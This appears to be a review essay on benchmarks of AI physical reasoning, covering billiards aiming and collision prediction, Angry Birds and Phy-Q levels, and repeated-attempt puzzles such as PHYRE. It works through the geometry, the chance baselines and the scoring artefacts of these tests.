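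The varied shots are harder to interpret. Variety alone doesn't show skill, because the random baseline also varies its shots and wins nearly half its games. It shows at most that a model is responding to changes on the table, which GPT-4o-mini was not. o4-mini wins at almost the same pace as the baseline. It had won 10, 21, 30 and 40 per cent of its games by shots three, six, nine and twelve, and the baseline had won 10, 18, 31 and 40 per cent.

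Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better overall, but nearly all its wins came early. It had won 69 per cent of its games by the sixth shot and added only 3.5 points in the next nine. In the games still going after shot six, its chance of winning was about 1.3 per cent per shot, compared with about 4.9 per cent for the random baseline. A player who understood the table should not become worse than chance in the second half of a game, when there are usually fewer balls in the way. More likely, the model often played the same opening sequence, which happened to work on the starting table, and played badly in the games where it had strayed from that sequence.

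## Can models aim a shot or predict a collision in billiards?

In DeepPHY, software aimed every billiards shot, but two newer tests leave more to the model. *PoolBench*, from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, requires a model to give the angle and speed of a shot. In *BilliardPhys-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) show a model the start of a shot and ask what will happen. Both tests score each shot separately, so a model can't make up for seven bad shots with a lucky eighth.

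### Three hundred shots without a pot

*PoolBench* gives a model a written description of an eight-ball pool table, the model replies with an aim angle and a cue speed, and a deterministic simulator plays the shot. Three leading language models and three small open ones each took one shot at 50 fixed layouts in seven categories of difficulty. None of the 300 shots potted a ball. Misread pictures can't explain this, because the models received the table as text.

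Random play would have done about as badly. Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* that a random shot potted the chosen ball on 0.7 per cent of layouts in their own billiards simulator. At that rate, 300 random shots would pot about two balls, and roughly one time in eight they would pot none. The six models were tested in a different simulator, so the comparison is loose, but their potting figures are no evidence that they did better than chance.

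The models did better at hitting the right ball. *PoolBench* also counts the shots in which the first ball the white ball hits is one the rules allow. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, managed this on 54 per cent of its shots (95 per cent confidence interval 40.4 to 67.0). From a metre away, the white ball hits a particular ball only if the aim is within about 3.3 degrees of that ball's centre, so a random direction would hit it about 2 per cent of the time. Even with seven legal balls on the table, random aim would succeed on perhaps one shot in eight. The model therefore used the balls' approximate positions to aim.

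But a rule of thumb, always aiming at the centre of the nearest legal ball, might have beaten it. This rule would make a legal contact whenever no other ball stood in the way, so it would score above 54 per cent unless that line was blocked in nearly half of the layouts. Claude Sonnet 4 also dates from 2025, and the benchmark leaves testing models that reason at length before they answer to future work.

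### Where to aim

The instructions in *PoolBench* explained the standard method of aiming, which uses a "ghost ball". Alciatore (2011), in *Aim, Align, Sight*, defines this as the place where the white ball must be at the moment of impact to send the target ball in the intended direction. Suppose a table is 2 metres long and 1 metre wide, with a pocket in the corner at (2, 1). The target ball is at (1.6, 0.7) and the white ball at (0.6, 0.4). The calculation has three steps:

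1. Draw the line from the target ball to the pocket. It runs 0.4 metres along the table and 0.3 across, so it is 0.5 metres long.
2. Continue this line backwards from the centre of the target ball by one ball diameter, 0.057 metres. This puts the centre of the ghost ball at about (1.554, 0.666).
3. Aim the white ball at that point. From (0.6, 0.4), it lies 0.954 metres along and 0.266 across, which gives an angle of 15.56 degrees.

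According to Dr. Dave Pool Info, a common mistake is to aim the white ball's centre at the spot on the target ball where the two should touch. That spot is only half a diameter behind the target ball's centre. In this example, the mistake changes the aim from 15.56 to 16.15 degrees, and the target ball misses the middle of the pocket by about 9 centimetres.

A difference of 0.6 degrees matters so much because the collision magnifies it. Let *d* be the distance the white ball travels before contact, *D* the diameter of a ball, φ the cut angle and Δφ the error in aim. Alciatore (2003), in *Margin of error based on distance and cut angle*, derives the resulting error in the target ball's direction, Δθ:

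Δθ = arcsin[(*d*/*D*) × sin Δφ + sin(φ + Δφ)] − φ − Δφ

For a straight shot, φ is zero and small errors grow by a factor of *d*/*D*. If the white ball travels 1 metre, the factor is 1/0.057, or about 17.5, so an aim that is half a degree off sends the target ball almost 9 degrees off. Cut shots need more accurate aim. Alciatore calculates that when the white ball is about 1.4 metres from the target ball, and the target ball is the same distance from the pocket, the aim has to be accurate to 0.083 degrees for a straight shot and to 0.043 degrees for a 60-degree cut.

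### Rounding is not enough to explain the failure

A model that worked out the ghost ball correctly could still miss because it rounded its answer. In the example, rounding 15.56 to 16 degrees sends the target ball about 7 centimetres wide of the pocket's middle, while rounding to 15.6 sends it only 6 millimetres wide. One experiment proposed in *PoolBench* would test how much rounding matters.

Geometry limits how often a whole-degree angle can pot a ball. Alciatore estimates the usable width of a pocket by subtracting 2 inches from its mouth, which leaves 2.5 inches (6.4 centimetres) for a common size. If the object ball is half a metre from the pocket, this width covers about 7.3 degrees. With the cue ball 1 metre from the object ball, the range of aims that will pot a straight shot is 17.5 times narrower, or about 0.41 degrees. A whole-degree angle falls inside that range about 41 per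 cent of the time. When both distances are 1.4 metres, the chance is about 11 per cent.

So rounding would ruin most correct plans, but a model that made no other mistake would still pot a fair number of balls. If only 100 of the 300 shots were clear, and each had an 11 per cent chance, the probability of potting nothing would be about one in 100,000. Most of the angles must therefore have been wrong before rounding. The missed contacts also point to this, since an error of half a degree is far too small to cause a complete miss at 1 metre.

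Friction between the balls may account for some of the misses. It pulls the target ball slightly off the ghost-ball line, an effect Alciatore calls throw, which is strongest on slow shots with a cut of about 30 degrees. If the simulator includes throw, even a perfect ghost-ball calculation will be slightly off. *PoolBench*'s comparison program, the Oracle, can correct for this because it searches a small grid of speeds and slightly altered angles around the geometric solution, while the models had to give one answer.

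Another proposed experiment would separate choosing a target from calculating the angle. A model might aim correctly at an impossible pocket, or choose the easiest ball but miscalculate the angle. Both count as misses, but only the first is a mistake about which shots are possible.

Older models also failed at a simpler task of this kind. *SimLM* (Memery, Lapata and Subr, 2023) asked language models for a height and a horizontal speed at which to throw a ball so that its third bounce would land within 1 metre of a point 50 metres away. On flat ground and without examples, GPT-3.5-turbo missed by 19 metres on average and PaLM-2 by 35. Showing PaLM-2 two worked examples and letting it try its answers in a simulator reduced its error to 15 metres. However, the models could not have calculated the answer exactly, because they were not told how much speed the ball would lose at each bounce.

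### A system that learned to aim

Some AI systems that are not vision-language models have learned to aim from a picture. Razlighi and colleagues trained image and video generators to draw the next move on a picture of the current position. For billiards, they used 200,000 layouts with a white ball, a red target ball and up to four others. A solver simulated 12,960 shots on each layout and chose one in the middle of the widest range of angles that worked. The trained system drew a line for the aim and a bar for the power, and a decoder turned the drawing into a shot.

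On 2,000 new layouts, the best version potted the red ball 47.9 per cent of the time. To test for memorisation, Razlighi and colleagues also ran a program that copied the shot from the most similar training layout, which succeeded only 19.0 per cent of the time. The large difference suggests the system had learned something about how balls move that carried over to new positions. It never received the rules or the physics in words.

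The video generator did best. Its training clips also showed how the balls moved after the shot, while the image generator, which reached 28.0 per cent, learned only to draw the shot itself. Learning to predict the motion may have helped, but the two systems started from different models, so the billiards scores alone aren't enough to establish this. In chess, the team trained the same video model with and without the moves that followed. The version trained with them chose the next move correctly 24.6 per cent of the time, compared with 21.4 per cent for the version trained without them.

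### Predicting what a shot will do

Wang and colleagues took away the choice of shot altogether. Their program places seven balls at random, gives the white one a random velocity and simulates the next 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 seconds, with 200 scenes for each length of time. The model sees a picture of the starting position with numbered balls, coordinate axes, an arrow for the direction of the white ball and its speed in figures. It then answers three questions:

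- Which of the other six balls will the white ball hit?
- Which of the four walls will it hit?
- Where will every ball be at the end of the period?

Every scene is different, so a model can't get a perfect score by repeating one lucky answer. GPT-5.5 came first with an overall score of 73.58 per cent, followed by GPT-5.4-Pro with 72.29. The overall score is a weighted average, with 40 per cent for the positions and 30 per cent for each of the other two tasks.

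The ranking of the top models is less certain than it looks. Wang and colleagues give averages on all three tasks for three models. Applying the stated weights to those averages gives totals 1.5 to 2.5 points higher than the published ones, and the top two models are only 1.3 points apart.

The tasks ranked the models very differently:

| Model | Ball collisions, average over 1 to 5 seconds | Positions after 1 second |
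|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 78.02 | 87.93 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.43 | 86.93 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 47.66 | 57.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.01 | 77.93 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.66 | 80.86 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 placed the balls well but did badly on collisions. Claude Opus 4.7 also predicted wall hits poorly, scoring 22.55 per cent. Qwen3.6-Plus, by contrast, scored 87.39 per cent on wall hits, close to GPT-5.5's 90.34, but its position score was much lower and fell to 44.71 per cent after five seconds.

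Wang and colleagues conclude that some models produce plausible final positions for the balls without representing what caused them, such as which balls collided. The procedure may partly explain this result. Each question went to the model in a separate call, so the model didn't have to make its answers agree. It could also reason step by step about collisions and walls, but not about positions.

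The collision score rose from 15.66 per cent with GPT-5.4 to 78.02 per cent with GPT-5.4-Pro, a version that reasons for longer. Both GPT-5.4-Pro and GPT-5.5 used about eight times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) as the other models. GPT-5.4's low score is therefore a poor measure of what the underlying model can do when it has time to calculate.

### What "nothing moves" would score

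Wang and colleagues use the term "stasis bias" for a common failure in which models tend to predict that nothing will interact when an outcome is hard to work out. This is also a rule of thumb, and it matters how well the rule scores.

The paper counts a predicted position as correct if it lies within one ball radius of the true position, but it doesn't state how the seven predictions in a scene combine into a score. If the score is the average over all balls, copying the starting positions would score well. The settings produce a collision in about half of the scenes. In the other half, only the white ball moves, so copying gets six of the seven balls right, or 86 per cent. If each collision moved only one other ball, copying would get five right in those scenes, or 71 per cent, and the overall average would be about 79 per cent. If each collision moved three other balls, the average would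 be about 64 per cent.

These figures are close to the published scores. After one second, GPT-5.4 scored 80.86 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 77.93. Only the two leading models were clearly above 79. After five seconds, when collisions have had time to set more balls moving, the leaders were still above 60 per cent.

It is much more plausible that the position score is an average over the balls than that a scene counts only if all seven positions are right. Under the stricter rule, copying the starting positions would score almost nothing, because the white ball always moves. But GPT-5.4 would have had to place every ball correctly in four scenes out of five, without written reasoning, while scoring only 25.76 per cent on collisions over the same second. If the score is an average, Qwen3.6-Plus must have misplaced some balls that never moved, since it got only 57 per cent right after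 one second, and part of its weakness may be in reading coordinates off the picture.

The collision scores need a different explanation. A model that always answered "no collision" would get every ball right in about half of the scenes. It would score around 90 per cent if each ball were counted separately, because the white ball usually misses most of the others. GPT-5.4 scored 15.66 per cent, far below both figures, so under ordinary accuracy its score couldn't have come from denying every collision.

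More likely, the score depends mainly on how many of the real collisions a model finds. Results for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro support this. It raised fewer false alarms than its predecessor but missed more true collisions, and it scored 26.37 per cent, down from its predecessor's 33.36. If the scoring works this way, answering "nothing moves" would earn close to zero for collisions and a high mark for positions. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 show the same pattern, so their apparently good spatial reasoning could be little more than copying the picture.

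A copying program with a position score of 64 to 79 per cent would get 26 to 32 points of the overall score without predicting any motion. Qwen3-VL-Plus scored 22.23 in total. Scoring only the balls that moved, or publishing the copying program's result next to the models', would remove this advantage.

### Straight lines and mirrors

The physics in these scenes is simpler than on a real table. The balls have no spin, lose no energy in collisions, and meet hardly any friction. With a friction coefficient of 0.002, a rolling ball slows by 0.002 × 9.8 = 0.0196 metres per second every second. In five seconds it loses about 0.1 metres per second and travels 25 centimetres less than it would without friction. A ball that starts at 1 metre per second would roll 25.5 metres in 51 seconds, more than twelve lengths of the table. *One Shot, Twenty-One Balls* (Kantor, 2026) cites measured decelerations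 of 0.124 to 0.126 metres per second every second on a real snooker table, about six times as much.

The third task is to predict where the balls will be at a set time. Wang and colleagues describe it in their abstract as predicting the positions after motion stops, but at this level of friction few moving balls stop within five seconds.

Until the white ball hits another ball, a player can find its path by extending its line of motion as if the walls weren't there, then folding the line back onto the table. This works because a bounce off a wall looks like a straight line into a mirror image of the table. Suppose a ball starts at (0.6, 0.4) on the 2-by-1 table and moves at 0.8 metres per second along it and 0.6 across. Ignoring friction and the size of the ball, it would reach (4.6, 3.4) after five seconds if there were no walls. Folding the line back puts the ball at (0.6, 0.6), after two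 hits on the end walls and three on the side walls.

Friction changes how far the ball gets along this path but not the path itself, so a player can nearly always ignore it for the first two questions. It matters for the last question, because after five seconds it shortens the distance travelled by 25 centimetres, which is much more than a ball's radius. However, the instructions include the formula, and the five-second correction is the same at any speed, as long as the ball is still moving.

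Collisions between balls make prediction difficult because each one magnifies small errors, as it does in aiming. For an extreme case, Kantor gives a computer-checked proof that one stroke can pot all 21 balls from a specially built snooker position in a simplified model. The direction of the stroke must fall within a window 9.5 × 10⁻⁴³ radians wide, mainly because the balls pass the motion through a long chain of thin cuts. In another position, where the white ball hits twelve balls directly, the window is at least a twentieth of a degree. A model that reads the coordinates from a picture can follow one or two collisions at best before the error from uncertain starting positions exceeds a ball radius.

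That limit applies to people as well, but Wang and colleagues collected no human scores, which they list as a limitation. They write that people do this easily. Most people could probably say which ball a shot will hit first, but predicting the positions of seven balls to within a ball radius after five seconds is much harder. Without human scores, we can't tell whether 60 per cent after five seconds is a poor result or a remarkable one.

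Even so, the high collision scores are better evidence of forward prediction than any score in DeepPHY's Pooltool game. GPT-5.4-Pro and GPT-5.5 had to work out each new scene, and if the scoring works as it seems to, they could not have scored above 70 per cent by copying the picture or denying collisions. They may have calculated the answers, but calculation is still a general method.

### What would have happened otherwise

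The remaining test, *CausalPool* (Cui, 2025), covers what-if questions. It uses a three-rung ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is about what one observes, the middle one about what an action will do, and the top one about what would have happened otherwise, for example if the same ball had started faster. To answer a top-rung question, a player has to work out from the video how the ball moved, change one thing and run the motion again.

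Cui and co-workers made 16,384 videos of a single billiard ball with Pooltool and wrote multiple-choice questions about them. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model, each on one kind of question. If answering "what would have happened?" depends on being able to answer "what happened?", a model trained on the first question should also get better at the second. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 25.

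| Training | What would have happened? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 27 | about 38 |
| Only on what happened | 38 | 84 |
| Only on what would have happened | 70 | 45 |

Training on the top rung raised the model's score there from 27 to 70 per cent, but its score for describing the video rose by only 7 points. In one example, the model reported a wall hit that never happened but correctly predicted the ball's path after a change in velocity. Cui calls the trained model a "blind simulator" and concludes that it learned to connect the wording of a change with an outcome while largely ignoring the video.

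The scores fit that explanation, but they also fit a milder one, in which the model may have used the video to answer the what-if questions without learning to express what it saw in the form the descriptive questions require. Asking the what-if questions without the video would test which is right. If the score stayed near 70 per cent, the model would be getting its answers from the text, perhaps with rules such as "a faster ball reaches more walls", which can eliminate wrong options without any simulation.

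*QuantiPhy*, a set of more than 3,300 questions that ask for numbers about videos, similarly found that models relied more on what they remembered about the world than on the video and the figures in the question. One question gives the diameter of a billiard ball, 57.4 millimetres, and asks for the speed of the orange ball one second into the video. A viewer can use the diameter as a scale, measure how many ball widths the orange ball covers in a short time, and convert the result to centimetres per second. A remembered typical speed for a billiard ball is believable, but it stays the same however fast the ball in the video is moving.

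## What do Angry Birds and other projectile games measure?

A remembered launch angle can mislead a player just as a remembered speed can. In Angry Birds and similar games, the player throws something, and then only gravity acts on it until it hits a target. Without air resistance, an object that leaves the ground at speed *v* and angle θ lands on level ground at a distance of

range = *v*² sin 2θ / *g*

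where *g* is the strength of gravity, about 9.8 metres per second every second on Earth. At 20 metres per second, a target 30 metres away needs an angle of about 24 degrees. If gravity were half as strong, the same target would need about 11 degrees, and a shot at the old 24 degrees would fly 60 metres.

Suppose one player has memorised which angle works at each distance, and another understands how flight works. Under normal gravity both hit the target every time and get the same score. If gravity halves, the first player has to relearn the angles by trial and error, while the second needs only one missed shot to correct the aim. If that shot lands twice as far away as expected, *v*²/*g* must have doubled, and the formula gives 11 degrees for the next shot. A player in between, who knows only that lowering a flat shot makes it land closer, will also get to 11 degrees, but after several tries.

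Angry Birds is harder than this because the pigs sit on and inside buildings. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026) gives the more general equation for the height *z* of the object when it has travelled a horizontal distance *x*:

*z* = *x* tan θ − *g x*² / (2 *v*² cos² θ)

Hitting a pig on top of a 5-metre tower, still 30 metres away, takes a launch angle of about 36 degrees instead of 24. The equation stops applying when the bird hits the tower. The player therefore has to choose a point where a hit will destroy the pigs, as well as get the bird there, and can be good at aiming but bad at choosing where to aim.

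### DeepPHY's 34 levels

In DeepPHY's version of Angry Birds, the model itself aims each bird by giving an angle and a power. Rounding the angle to a whole degree does little harm, unlike in billiards. In the 30-metre example, it moves the landing point by at most half a metre.

Xu and colleagues used 34 levels from the first chapter of the commercial game. The last column of the table gives the 95 per cent confidence interval (by Wilson's method), the range of true success rates that would fit the result.

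| Player | Levels solved | Success rate (%) | Interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 6 | 17.65 | 8 to 34 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model | 14 | 41.18 | 26 to 58 |
| People | 22 | 64.71 | 48 to 79 |

The intervals for the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and for random play overlap. This doesn't prove that the two are equally good, but the evidence for a difference is weak. If they were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 6 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test). Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also the best of 16 models, and the top score among that many is usually partly due to luck.

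The models as a group did better against chance in Angry Birds than in billiards, where half of them lost to random play. Fifteen of the 16 solved more levels than the random baseline, and Qwen-3B tied with it. On average the models solved about ten levels, or 29 per cent. However, the baseline is imprecise. Every score is a whole number of levels out of 34, which suggests that each player went through the levels once, and the true rate for random play could be as high as 34 per cent. Repeating the random baseline many times would measure that rate more precisely.

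Xu and colleagues also counted the stars players earned. Completing a level earns one to three stars, depending on how few birds the player used and how much of the building fell. Some models earned slightly more stars per completed level than people did (2.30 for Qwen-72B against 2.00, for example), and Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that a model's solutions are often good when it does succeed. But the random baseline earned 2.33, more than any model. This is probably because weak players complete only the easy levels, where stars are easier to earn, while people also completed hard levels with one or two stars. A fair comparison would count stars only on levels that both players had completed.

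Another problem is that the levels come from a popular commercial game. Players have published walkthroughs of it for years, so the models' training data may include descriptions of some levels. A walkthrough seldom gives an angle in degrees or a power between 0 and 1, so it wouldn't supply the exact shot. But it could easily identify the block to hit, which is the harder part of many levels.

Xu and colleagues found that models sometimes hit a pig standing in the open but consistently struggled to bring down a building on top of one. Human players looked for a weak point, such as a single block holding up a tower. The models also failed to plan for how one bird's impact would change the structure for the next. We would expect the models' pattern of results from a player who followed the rule "shoot at a pig you can see". But the finding comes from reading through failures. A stronger test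 would sort the 34 levels into those that a direct hit can solve and those that need a collapse, and report a score for each group.

### Scripted players and Phy-Q

The AIBIRDS competition for programs that play Angry Birds started in 2012, long before vision-language models could try the game. Scripted programs generally beat trained neural networks there. In 2016 AI researchers expected a program to outplay people within about four years, but Xue, Pinto and colleagues (2021), in *Phy-Q as a Measure for Physical Reasoning Intelligence*, reported that none had come close. They tested four of the scripted programs on levels from the 2021 competition and on their own new set of levels, Phy-Q. The Phy-Q score sets average human play at 100 and random play at 0.

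| Program | How it chooses a shot | Competition levels passed (%) | Phy-Q score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bambirds | one of nine strategies, such as starting a domino effect or hitting blocks that support heavy objects | 27 | 14 |
| Eagle's Wing | shoots at pigs, high round objects or structures, or destroys as many blocks as it can | 20 | 12 |
| Datalab | shoots at pigs, structures or round blocks, depending on the level and the birds left | 20 | 7 |
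| Pig Shooter | picks a pig at random and shoots straight at it | 0 | −2 |

Phy-Q covers 15 physical scenarios, including rolling, falling, bouncing, toppling a block of the right height and clearing a path. Each scenario has two to eight templates, 75 in all, and each template has 100 levels with the objects in different places. Phy-Q is meant to test strategy rather than precision, so a built-in planner works out the bird's flight once the player has picked a target. A player who knows the right rule for a level, such as "hit the round block so that it rolls into the pig", should be able to solve it in one shot.

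Some levels can't be solved by following an obvious rule of thumb, such as always taking the shot that kills the most pigs. In one, two pigs sit on a round block above a third pig. If the player kills the top two first, the block rolls down and seals the entrance to the third, so the player has to kill the third pig first.

Twenty volunteers without much experience of the game solved almost every level within five attempts. They needed 1.86 attempts on average and thought for about 24 seconds per level. To compute the Phy-Q score, Xue and colleagues take the difference between a program's pass rate and the human average in each scenario, and divide it by the standard deviation among people. *Z* is the average of the results, and

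score = 100 + 100 × *Z* / |*Z* of random play|

Random play was about 7.4 standard deviations below people. Bambirds, at 14, was still about 6.3 below.

Pig Shooter's results are the most useful for interpreting scores in such games. The planner handles the flight, so this program never miscalculates a trajectory and lacks only a way to choose what to hit. It did extremely well in the two scenarios where the player only has to hit a pig once or several times, and worse than random play in the rest. Xue and colleagues therefore left those two scenarios out of the Phy-Q score. DeepPHY has no equivalent of Pig Shooter. Running one on its 34 levels would show how many can be solved by direct hits alone, and whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 14, did better than that.

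Xue and colleagues also trained neural networks to play by trial and error, rewarding them for each level passed, and tested two kinds of generalisation. To test local generalisation, they trained a network on 80 levels of a template and had it play the other 20. To test broad generalisation, they trained a network on some templates of a scenario and had it play other templates that needed the same physical rule. In the rolling scenario, for example, the network practised rolling the bird down a ramp into a pig, then had to roll the bird along a flat surface into one.

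The networks beat the three competition winners on new levels from familiar templates, but lost to them on unfamiliar templates. On the familiar templates, networks that received a list of the objects passed about 33 per cent of levels, those that received screenshots passed about 24 per cent, and the winners passed about 15 per cent. On unfamiliar templates, the networks fell to between 9 and 14 per cent, and the winners passed almost twice as many levels as the networks. Xue and colleagues conclude that the networks, like the player with the table of angles, had learned patterns specific to the templates.

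The scripted programs and their programmers had never seen the Phy-Q levels either, so the programs' advantage must come from rules general enough to work on new levels. Their scores also closely match the rules they have. Datalab and Eagle's Wing, which have a rule about rolling round objects, did best in the rolling scenario. Bambirds, the only one with a rule about blocks that protect a pig, led in the falling and path-clearing scenarios. A rule such as "roll round things" is far better than "shoot at the pig", but a program with that rule still can't work out what to do in a situation its programmer didn't foresee.

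### What happens when the physics changes

Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *NovPhy*, altered five of the Phy-Q scenarios using eight changes, including a fan that blows objects to the right, round wooden blocks that became magnetic, and gravity that pulls upwards. A program plays up to 40 normal levels and then 40 changed ones. The designers made sure that nobody could solve a changed level while avoiding the effect of the change. An earlier paper, *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (2021), had recommended Angry Birds for this sort of work because its physics is easy to vary and it has many levels.

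The table gives the percentage of changed levels passed late in a sequence, counting the last 20 of 40 for programs and the last two of four for the 47 human volunteers. Both networks first trained on the normal levels. The adapting network kept learning afterwards, and the testers told it when the levels had changed.

| Change | People | Fixed network | Adapting network | Datalab | Random play |
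|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colour for a pig or block | 95 | 65 | 79 | 37 | 1 |
| Fan | 85 | 6 | 73 | 5 | 1 |
| Magnetic blocks | 69 | 10 | 75 | 10 | 6 |
| Slingshot on the other side | 97 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gravity upwards | 92 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The fixed network passed 65 per cent of levels with changed colours, which don't affect motion, but only 6 per cent of levels with the fan. So its skill depended heavily on objects moving as they had in training. Part of the drop, though, came from Gamage and colleagues giving each changed level a different solution from its normal counterpart. A player who repeated the old shot would fail even if the physics hardly mattered. The adapting network recovered well from both the fan and the magnets. On the magnets it ended slightly above people, although it had ten times as many changed levels to learn from as they did.

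The zeros for upward gravity mostly reflect how the programs had to play. The formula needs only a change of sign. In the 30-metre example, the player would aim 24 degrees below the horizontal and the bird would curve up to the target. Gamage and colleagues explain that the programs couldn't do this because they relied on the trajectory planner, which assumes normal gravity and so computes the wrong release point for any target. The slingshot results confirm this, since every program also scored zero when the slingshot was moved to the right, which changes no law of physics. Random play, which picks release points without the planner, did better than any of the others under upward gravity. DeepPHY would have a similar problem, because it accepts only angles from 0 to 90 degrees, which rules out a downward shot.

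People adapted to upward gravity almost at once. They noticed the change on the first level and averaged 85 per cent over all four levels. They also had the advantage of being able to aim anywhere.

NovPhy tested no vision-language models. A cleaner version of this control for them would keep the level the same and change only the physics. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, describes this as the common protocol that recent benchmarks point towards. The tester fixes the starting state, changes one action or physical parameter, and checks that the right outcome changes and everything unrelated stays the same. In Angry Birds, a tester could halve gravity on levels where a direct hit is enough, and compare the angles a model chooses before and after. A lower angle would be evidence that the model uses gravity to choose its shots, while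 an unchanged angle would indicate memory or habit.

A still picture doesn't show how strong gravity is, so the model must either be told or find out from a shot, and these test different abilities. If a model is told that gravity is half its usual strength and still overshoots, it has trouble using the physics. A model that adjusts only when told may be unable to infer the strength of gravity from motion.

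Judging gravity from motion seems to be hard for small models without training. In *PhysEditWorld* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B watched 170 short gameplay clips and had to say whether gravity was low, normal or high. It was right 24.71 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. The clips contained the information needed, since an object takes 0.64 seconds to fall 2 metres under normal gravity and 0.90 seconds under half gravity. After further training on similar clips, the same model got 95.29 per cent right, and its typical error in estimating the strength of gravity fell from 95 per cent to about 6 per cent. The failure before training therefore doesn't mean that such a model can't learn the task, though the test clips came from the same dataset as the training clips.

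Models may also answer from habit without really using the video. *InfiniteWorld* (2026) tests for this with scenes in which gravity is reversed. One type of question asks whether an object will be higher, lower or in about the same place after a fixed time. Someone relying on ordinary experience would say that a loose object will be lower, which is wrong in these scenes. In *NewtPhys*, Cavada, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested 56 vision-language models and found that they did reasonably well on common-sense questions but struggled with Newtonian physics. Answering from habit could produce this pattern.

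### From written questions to thrown objects

Models do much better on written questions about projectile motion than at Angry Birds. *Interpretable Physics Reasoning and Performance Taxonomy in Vision-Language Models* (Pawar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models on more than 400 generated problems in four areas of physics. Projectile motion was the easiest area, with an average score of 0.83 out of 1. Even the smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 0.74. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.87, but it solved only seven of DeepPHY's 34 Angry Birds levels, one more than random play.

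The gap is not surprising, because a typical written problem gives the launch speed and angle. A player of the game has to work backwards from the landing point to the angle, using only distances on the screen, without knowing the launch speed or the strength of gravity.

A player can still calculate shots in this game, and on level ground one unobstructed shot provides everything needed. If a bird launched at 45 degrees and full power lands 600 pixels away, *v*²/*g* is 600 pixels, and a target 441 pixels away needs 24 degrees at the same power. DeepPHY's models see their earlier shots, so a model could do this after its first bird. In practice the bird usually hits a building before it lands, and then the player has to use the height equation instead. The calibration also uses up a bird, which matters in levels that allow only a few.

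Rules of thumb can cause mistakes in written physics too. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* includes a problem, adapted from the 2012 International Physics Olympiad, about the region a ball can reach when thrown at a fixed speed. One model wrote the correct equation of flight but then assumed an angle of 45 degrees as the standard case for a maximum. This gives a single path, but the boundary of the region touches paths at many angles. After training on problems generated with a simulator, the model used 45 degrees only for the furthest throw, and solved the problem by combining this with the fact that a ball goes highest when thrown straight up.

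The 45-degree rule also shows that changing gravity doesn't reveal every rule of thumb. From ground level, a throw goes farthest at 45 degrees whatever the speed or gravity, so a player who always uses that angle will do equally well on Earth and on the Moon if the goal is distance. The player has to account for gravity only when the target is at a set distance.

In *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (2025), language models design throwing machines in the construction game Besiege. After each trial, they receive the boulder's greatest distance, its greatest height and its position every 0.2 seconds. A model could ignore the positions and keep whichever changes make the boulder go further. To understand the flight, it could instead calculate gravity from three successive heights, because under normal gravity the change in height over each interval is 0.39 metres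 lower than over the one before. A tester can't tell which method the model used from the best distance alone.

*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* uses catapult puzzles in a two-dimensional simulator. The instructions state that gravity is 9.8 m/s², a value Angry Birds players never learn. A language model reads the records of failed launches and extracts a few mistakes and partial skills for later use. Some of these skills would be relations, such as "a heavier counterweight throws further", and others would be settings that happened to work in one level. Playing the same puzzles under a different gravity would distinguish these, since the relation would still hold but most of the settings would stop working.

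The most demanding tests change the rules of physics and leave the model to discover how. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) lets a model push, throw and move objects in a simulated world, and tells it that there may or may not be extra rules beyond ordinary physics. In one world, gravity rises and falls by 30 per cent in a six-second cycle. A short throw made when gravity is weakest goes about 43 per cent further than normal, and the same throw three seconds later falls about 23 per cent short. A table of launch angles doesn't help there unless the player also notices the timing. In another world, objects slow down sharply when they move faster than a certain speed, so a model that tried only gentle pushes would never discover the rule.

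One of these worlds follows ordinary physics throughout, so the test can catch a model that expects a trick and reports a strange law there. A test with only altered worlds would miss that mistake. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) requires a more exact answer. After a limited number of experiments with moving particles, the model has to explain the law in a few sentences and write a program that implements it. The program's predictions can be compared with the real motion from starting positions the model never tried.

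## Do models learn from failed attempts, or do extra tries do the work?

When a model experiments in an altered world, each trial gives it only information. In a puzzle game that allows ten attempts, each new attempt is also another chance to win by luck. In DeepPHY's version of PHYRE, where the player places one ball to start a chain of collisions, the random baseline solves 1.12 per cent of the puzzles on its first attempt and 7.64 per cent within ten, even though its choices don't depend on anything it sees. OpenAI's o3, the best of the 16 models, rises from 2.87 to 23.06 per cent. We can't tell from that rise alone whether o3 learned from its failed attempts.

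### What ten tries give without learning

Suppose a player solves a puzzle with probability *p* on each try and learns nothing in between. It fails all *K* tries with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*, so its chance of solving the puzzle at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

For o3, with *p* = 0.0287 and *K* = 10, this gives 25.3 per cent, slightly more than o3 achieved. The table shows the same comparison for other players, in percentages, using the direct prompt.

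| Game and player | First attempt | Within ten attempts | Formula for ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYRE, o3 | 2.87 | 23.06 | 25.3 |
| PHYRE, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.50 | 16.37 | 14.0 |
| PHYRE, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.40 | 8.97 | 3.9 |
| PHYRE, random baseline | 1.12 | 7.64 | 10.7 |
| I-PHYRE, o3 | 39.17 | 81.67 | 99.3 |
| I-PHYRE, Qwen-3B | 35.83 | 38.33 | 98.8 |
| I-PHYRE, random baseline | 20.50 | 62.50 | 89.9 |

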